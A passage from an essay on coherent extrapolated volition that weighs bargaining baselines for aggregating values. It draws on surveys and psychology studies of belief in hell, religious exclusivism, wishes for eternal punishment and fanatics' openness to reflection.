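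Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also find that bargaining is "somewhat less prone" to the kind of fanaticism that Szabo and colleagues found in the weighted sum, but not immune to it. In 2019 they tentatively preferred a form of addition that first puts the theories on a common scale. In the version published in 2024, they leave open whether that method or bargaining is better.

Yudkowsky's example shows how a small minority could still dominate. Suppose 1 per cent of people, the spoilants, value hell twice as much as owning the whole future. From a random-dictator baseline, the Nash solution gives them about 3 per cent of the future. If the baseline is everyone's worst outcome, it gives them the whole future. The other 99 per cent's gains are then measured relative to hell, so an empty future gives them 100 of the 101 units they could gain. Giving up the last unit lowers the product of everyone's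 gains less than satisfying the spoilants raises it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest "doing nothing" as another possible baseline. If that means liberty in the 100-person example, the believers can't use the prospect of enforcement in bargaining, and they can have missionaries only by giving the 90 people at least 90 of their 100 units. But in a country that already punishes apostates, doing nothing would leave the apostates to bargain for their freedom with people who may not want anything they can offer. One commenter on Cederborg's 2023 post added that real negotiations have to offer powerful parties more than they could take by force. If the exclusivists controlled the army, they might not accept a baseline of liberty.

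## What believers are found to want

The woman who fears for her neighbours and the fanatic who wants heretics to suffer are both invented, but pollsters and psychologists have asked real people about hell, salvation and religious law. The answers give some idea of how common such wishes are and whether new facts could change them. An extrapolation would start from these wishes, but the answers can't show where it would end, because the people who gave them didn't know everything an AI could find out.

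### How many people believe in hell, and for whom

*Religious and spiritual beliefs* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey from 2023–24 in which 55 per cent of American adults said they believed in hell and 67 per cent in heaven. Belief in hell was most common among evangelical Protestants (82 per cent), members of historically Black Protestant churches (81) and Muslims (77). It was 69 per cent among Catholics, 22 per cent among Jews and a quarter among people with no religious affiliation.

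Not all of these people share the woman's fear. The survey described hell as a place of eternal punishment for people who "have led bad lives, and die without being sorry". Someone could answer yes and still think that her kind, honest Hindu neighbour is safe. An exclusivist who thinks people go to hell for unbelief, however well they live, might answer no.

Another Pew survey is more directly relevant. In September 2021, Pew asked 6,485 adults about the afterlife (Christianity Today 2021). According to The Jerusalem Post, 31 per cent of the Christians said that theirs was the one true faith leading to eternal life in heaven, while 58 per cent said that several religions could lead there. Since about six in ten American adults are Christians, the exclusivists make up nearly a fifth of adults, roughly twice their share in the 100-person example. Evangelical Focus reports that 38 per cent of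 Protestants, and half of evangelical Protestants, held the exclusivist view, compared with 16 per cent of Catholics.

Most American Catholics therefore believe in hell without believing that other faiths lead to it. An extrapolation could preserve the woman's belief in hell and still end her fear for her neighbours by changing her mind about who goes there.

The 2023–24 survey also asked how much people had thought about God and religion in recent years. Ninety per cent of evangelicals and of Black Protestants said a great deal or quite a bit, compared with 70 per cent of Catholics and 68 per cent of mainline Protestants, who are less likely to believe in hell. People who fear hell have more reason to think about religion, and most of them do so among people who agree with them, so these figures are weak evidence that thinking longer strengthens the belief. Latter-day Saints think about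 religion nearly as much as evangelicals do (86 per cent), but only 54 per cent of them believe in hell.

### Religious law and the penalty for leaving

A person can think that only one faith saves without wanting the law to enforce it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) collects polls on what people want the law to do. About 20 per cent of American adults agree that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over every area of American society, and nearly a quarter say the Bible should have a great deal of influence on the country's laws. Using a 2013 Pew survey of 39 countries, Althaus and colleagues estimate that around 350 million Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam. They consider this a minimum because Pew did not survey Iran or Saudi Arabia.

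None of these questions is about converting outsiders by force. A death penalty for apostates applies only to people who have left the faith, and biblical influence on the law could mean anything from Sunday closing to a ban on other forms of worship. The polls also don't record people's reasons. Someone who supports the death penalty because she thinks apostates lead others to hell might drop it after learning that they don't, but learning this wouldn't give someone who thinks betraying the community deserves death a reason to change his mind.

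Answers also vary widely from place to place. In the World Values Survey of 2017–22, more than half of Iranians and more than 90 per cent of Pakistanis said that their own religion was the only acceptable one. Upbringing probably explains much of this variation. CEV would change people's upbringing by having them grow up farther together, so their current answers can't predict what they would think then.

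### Wanting a hell to exist

The woman would be delighted to learn that there is no hell, but other people might want to create one. To look for such people, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the answers of 1,084. They excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an invalid age. They asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, three questions later, what share deserves unbearable pain forever. They also excluded anyone whose answers to these two questions added up to more than 110 per cent.

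Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell "didn't exist, or if it stopped existing", people should create it "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The other two concerned whether participants would, if they could, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and whether the world should have one.

Many people contradicted themselves, so the researchers focused on those whose answers were "consistent and concerning". To qualify, a person had to score a statement at five or higher and say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. They also had to choose "Forever", the last of 11 options starting with "Not at all", when asked how long the most evil people should suffer such pain.

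| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| People should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The extra conditions make a large difference. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed that people should create hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent met every condition. Careless clicking can't easily explain that 10.5 per cent. If people answered at random, they would have a three in seven chance of agreeing with a statement and a one in eleven chance of choosing "Forever", so fewer than 4 per cent would meet every condition. The researchers would have excluded anyone who always gave the highest answer, because that person would have said that everybody deserves both bliss and torment.

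Althaus and colleagues also suspect that some participants used the question to express disapproval of evil people. The samples aren't representative of their countries. On one recruitment website, 39 per cent of the Americans called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 per cent on another. In Pakistan, only 13 per cent of the participants passed the checks.

One of the researchers later compared China with the United States. Depending on the statement, about 16–19 per cent of Chinese respondents gave consistent and concerning answers, compared with about 10–14 per cent of Americans, although most people in China are atheist or agnostic. A reader replied that the Chinese data looked unreliable. Before exclusions, a quarter of Chinese participants seemed to think that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserves eternal pain. After exclusions, a quarter still seemed to think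 that at least 10 per cent does, and some careless answers had probably remained. The safer conclusion is therefore that Chinese respondents were at least as punitive as Americans, not that they were more punitive. The British, who are also mostly atheist or agnostic, scored about the same as the Americans.

If that is right, people can want eternal punishment without believing in a God who inflicts it, and learning that there is no hell would not stop them from wanting it.

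Religion could still make a difference, since religious people within a country could be more punitive than their neighbours. Across the whole survey, people who said they would do more for their religion than any of its other followers were more likely to want to create hell. The correlation was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with a measure of sadism was 0.25.

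The survey also does not show how many people want to punish unbelief. More than half of participants thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7 per cent or more. Seven per cent is over 500 million people, far more than the number of tyrants and murderers in the world. But the statements refer only to "evil" or "deserving" people, which an exclusivist might take to mean heretics and an atheist might take to mean child abusers. Even a small number of people who meant heretics would matter under a rule like the random-dictator baseline, which rewards punitive wishes.

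Althaus and colleagues hope that people would not act on such answers, but they point out that a powerful AI might make carrying out a wish as quick and abstract as ticking a box. That is a good reason to fear an AI that does whatever people ask. CEV would instead be based on what the same people would want if they understood what a million years of pain is like and what had led the person suffering it to do wrong. Many would probably relent. We can't learn from the survey how many would not, because respondents had no chance to reconsider.

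### Whether belief in hell is ordinary belief

People who say they believe in hell often attend to the everyday needs of those they think are about to go there, which suggests that they don't believe in hell the way they believe in the road outside. Surveys don't distinguish between these two kinds of belief. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues in *Religious credence is not factual belief* (2014) that most religious belief is a separate attitude, which he calls religious credence. A factual belief guides what we do everywhere, and we give it up involuntarily when the evidence turns against it. A religious credence guides people mainly in religious settings and does not respond to ordinary evidence in the same way. Part of his evidence comes from a fishing village in Madagascar, where after hearing a story about a dead man's tomb, people were more likely to say that his mind still worked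 than after hearing one about his death in hospital.

Neil Levy replied in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (2017) that ordinary factual beliefs depend on context too, so context-dependence does not show that religious belief is a different attitude. A smoker may be sure that cigarettes kill but seldom think of it while smoking. On this account, the woman does believe that her neighbours are in danger, and her soup shows only that she isn't thinking about it.

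Each view both helps and hurts the same side of the debate over extrapolation. If Levy is right, facts could correct what the believer thinks, as the argument from fuller knowledge requires. But if she kept the belief, thinking longer would keep her attention on it, and she might become as extreme as the pessimists fear. If Van Leeuwen is right, she may have no factual belief to make consistent, and her concern for souls may be much weaker than her creed suggests. But evidence against hell might then leave her credence unchanged, because it never rested on evidence.

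They could each be right about different people. Althaus and colleagues mention interviews with failed suicide bombers, which suggest that many of them literally believe in heaven and hell and act accordingly. Such people are rare, and someone who dies for his own place in heaven may not care about anyone else's. Still, an AI would have to look at how each person's belief works, which no survey has measured, because it could not assume that everyone who recites the same creed holds it in the same way.

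### Asking what God wants

Many believers would say that their own wishes don't matter and that an AI should do what God wants. In *Thinking from God's perspective decreases biased valuation of the life of a nonbeliever* (2016), Jeremy Ginges and colleagues tested what happens when people try to take God's point of view. They gave 555 young Palestinian Muslims stories in which killing one man would save five children, who were either Palestinian or Jewish Israeli. When answering for themselves, many participants were more willing to approve of the killing if it saved Palestinian children. Fewer made that distinction when they answered as they thought Allah would.

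So a believer can think God is fairer than she is. If she wishes she saw people as God sees them, becoming more the person she wished she were could make her value unbelievers more. That might protect them from people who hate them, but not from the woman, who already loves them. Someone who came to value her neighbour's life as God does might be even more determined to save his soul. The stories were about earthly lives, and nobody asked the participants about salvation or force.

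There is also reason to doubt that believers' idea of God's point of view is independent of their own. Nicholas Epley and colleagues, in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric than estimates of other people's beliefs* (2009), found that Americans' own opinions on social and moral questions matched the opinions they attributed to God more closely than those they attributed to other people. When the researchers changed participants' opinions experimentally, the participants' estimates of God's opinions moved in the same direction, which suggests that the match doesn't arise only because people adopt what they take to be God's view.

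Yet the young Palestinians did not simply attribute their own views to God, since the answers they gave for him differed from their own. The two studies tested different people on different questions, and both could be right if believers start from their own opinion and adjust it toward what they think a just God would say. Extrapolation would then change the woman's idea of God as well as the woman herself. If growing up with her neighbours made her gentler, she would probably come to believe that God had always been gentle, and if it made her harsher, she might come to believe the opposite. So an AI could not settle what she wants just by asking what she thinks God wants.

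### Whether fanatics would resist reflection

All these studies leave open whether the most zealous believers would change. Althaus and colleagues argue that many would not. They estimate, very roughly, that 500 million to a billion people, or 6–12 per cent of humanity, are ideological fanatics, using support for ideological violence as the main sign. That measure probably counts some people who endorse a traditional penalty without hating anyone.

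They argue that a fanatic most wants his existing beliefs to be proved right. He does not accept that learning more should change them, and he might be more zealous if he became more the person he wished he were. They also doubt Yudkowsky's story of the cautious terrorists, whose humility comes with the skill needed to build a safe AI, because a real group could steal the technology and stay as arrogant as before.

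To illustrate the problem, they imagine that in 2040 a theocratic ruler who has had thousands of people tortured and executed obtains a superintelligent AI. To accept the truth, he would have to admit that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. They ask whether an AI that cared about him would spare him this pain by reshaping the world to fit his beliefs. But CEV could work out what he would want if he knew the truth, without telling him. The example is more troubling if his own wishes determine how the AI extrapolates him, as Yudkowsky's definition allows.

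Althaus and colleagues support the argument with surveys of ordinary people. About a fifth of participants in one study of Western countries leaned towards disagreeing with statements such as that people should always consider evidence against their beliefs. Thirty per cent of Americans say that if science conflicted with their religion, they would side with their religion. But a believer may say this because she expects science to turn out to be mistaken, as it sometimes has, and not because she would prefer her religion to the truth if she knew that the two differed. Althaus and colleagues concede that most people's idealised wishes might well favour truth, depending on how the AI idealises them. They also suggest that some fanatics might accept an honest inquiry if somebody presented it as a chance to confirm what they already know. This is close to Yudkowsky's promise that believers are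 covered if they are right.

In the comments, one reader asked who decides which ideologies count as fanatical, and said they would rather make everyone with power answer to the people affected than filter beliefs. Another, a sociologist from Indonesia, argued that worldviews that seem rational and universal can be just as dangerous. She pointed to the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in her country in 1965–66, which Western governments encouraged in the name of freedom. A co-author answered that fanatical anti-communism had driven the killings and that liberal principles condemn them. Another reader replied that Marxists defend their own principles in much the same way.

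Another comment was closer to the argument about eternal stakes: a person who is dogmatically certain about morality and thinks the far future contains almost infinite value could decide that it justifies any means now. The author agreed that this was a danger. If so, the reasoning that makes salvation stakes alarming doesn't require religion or a belief in hell, and an extrapolation that removed both might leave some people just as willing to sacrifice their neighbours.

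These objections are mostly about who is a fanatic, and don't settle whether fanatics would change their minds. A reader of the punishment survey proposed testing this by having the people who consistently wanted eternal torment talk to an AI that interviews them and gently nudges them towards more merciful views. Because the AI would push in only one direction, this would measure how easily they can be persuaded more than what they would conclude for themselves. A fairer test would give them good arguments on both sides and plenty of time. It would also need to question them again months later, because when AI persuasion changed people's political opinions, the effect had mostly disappeared after months.
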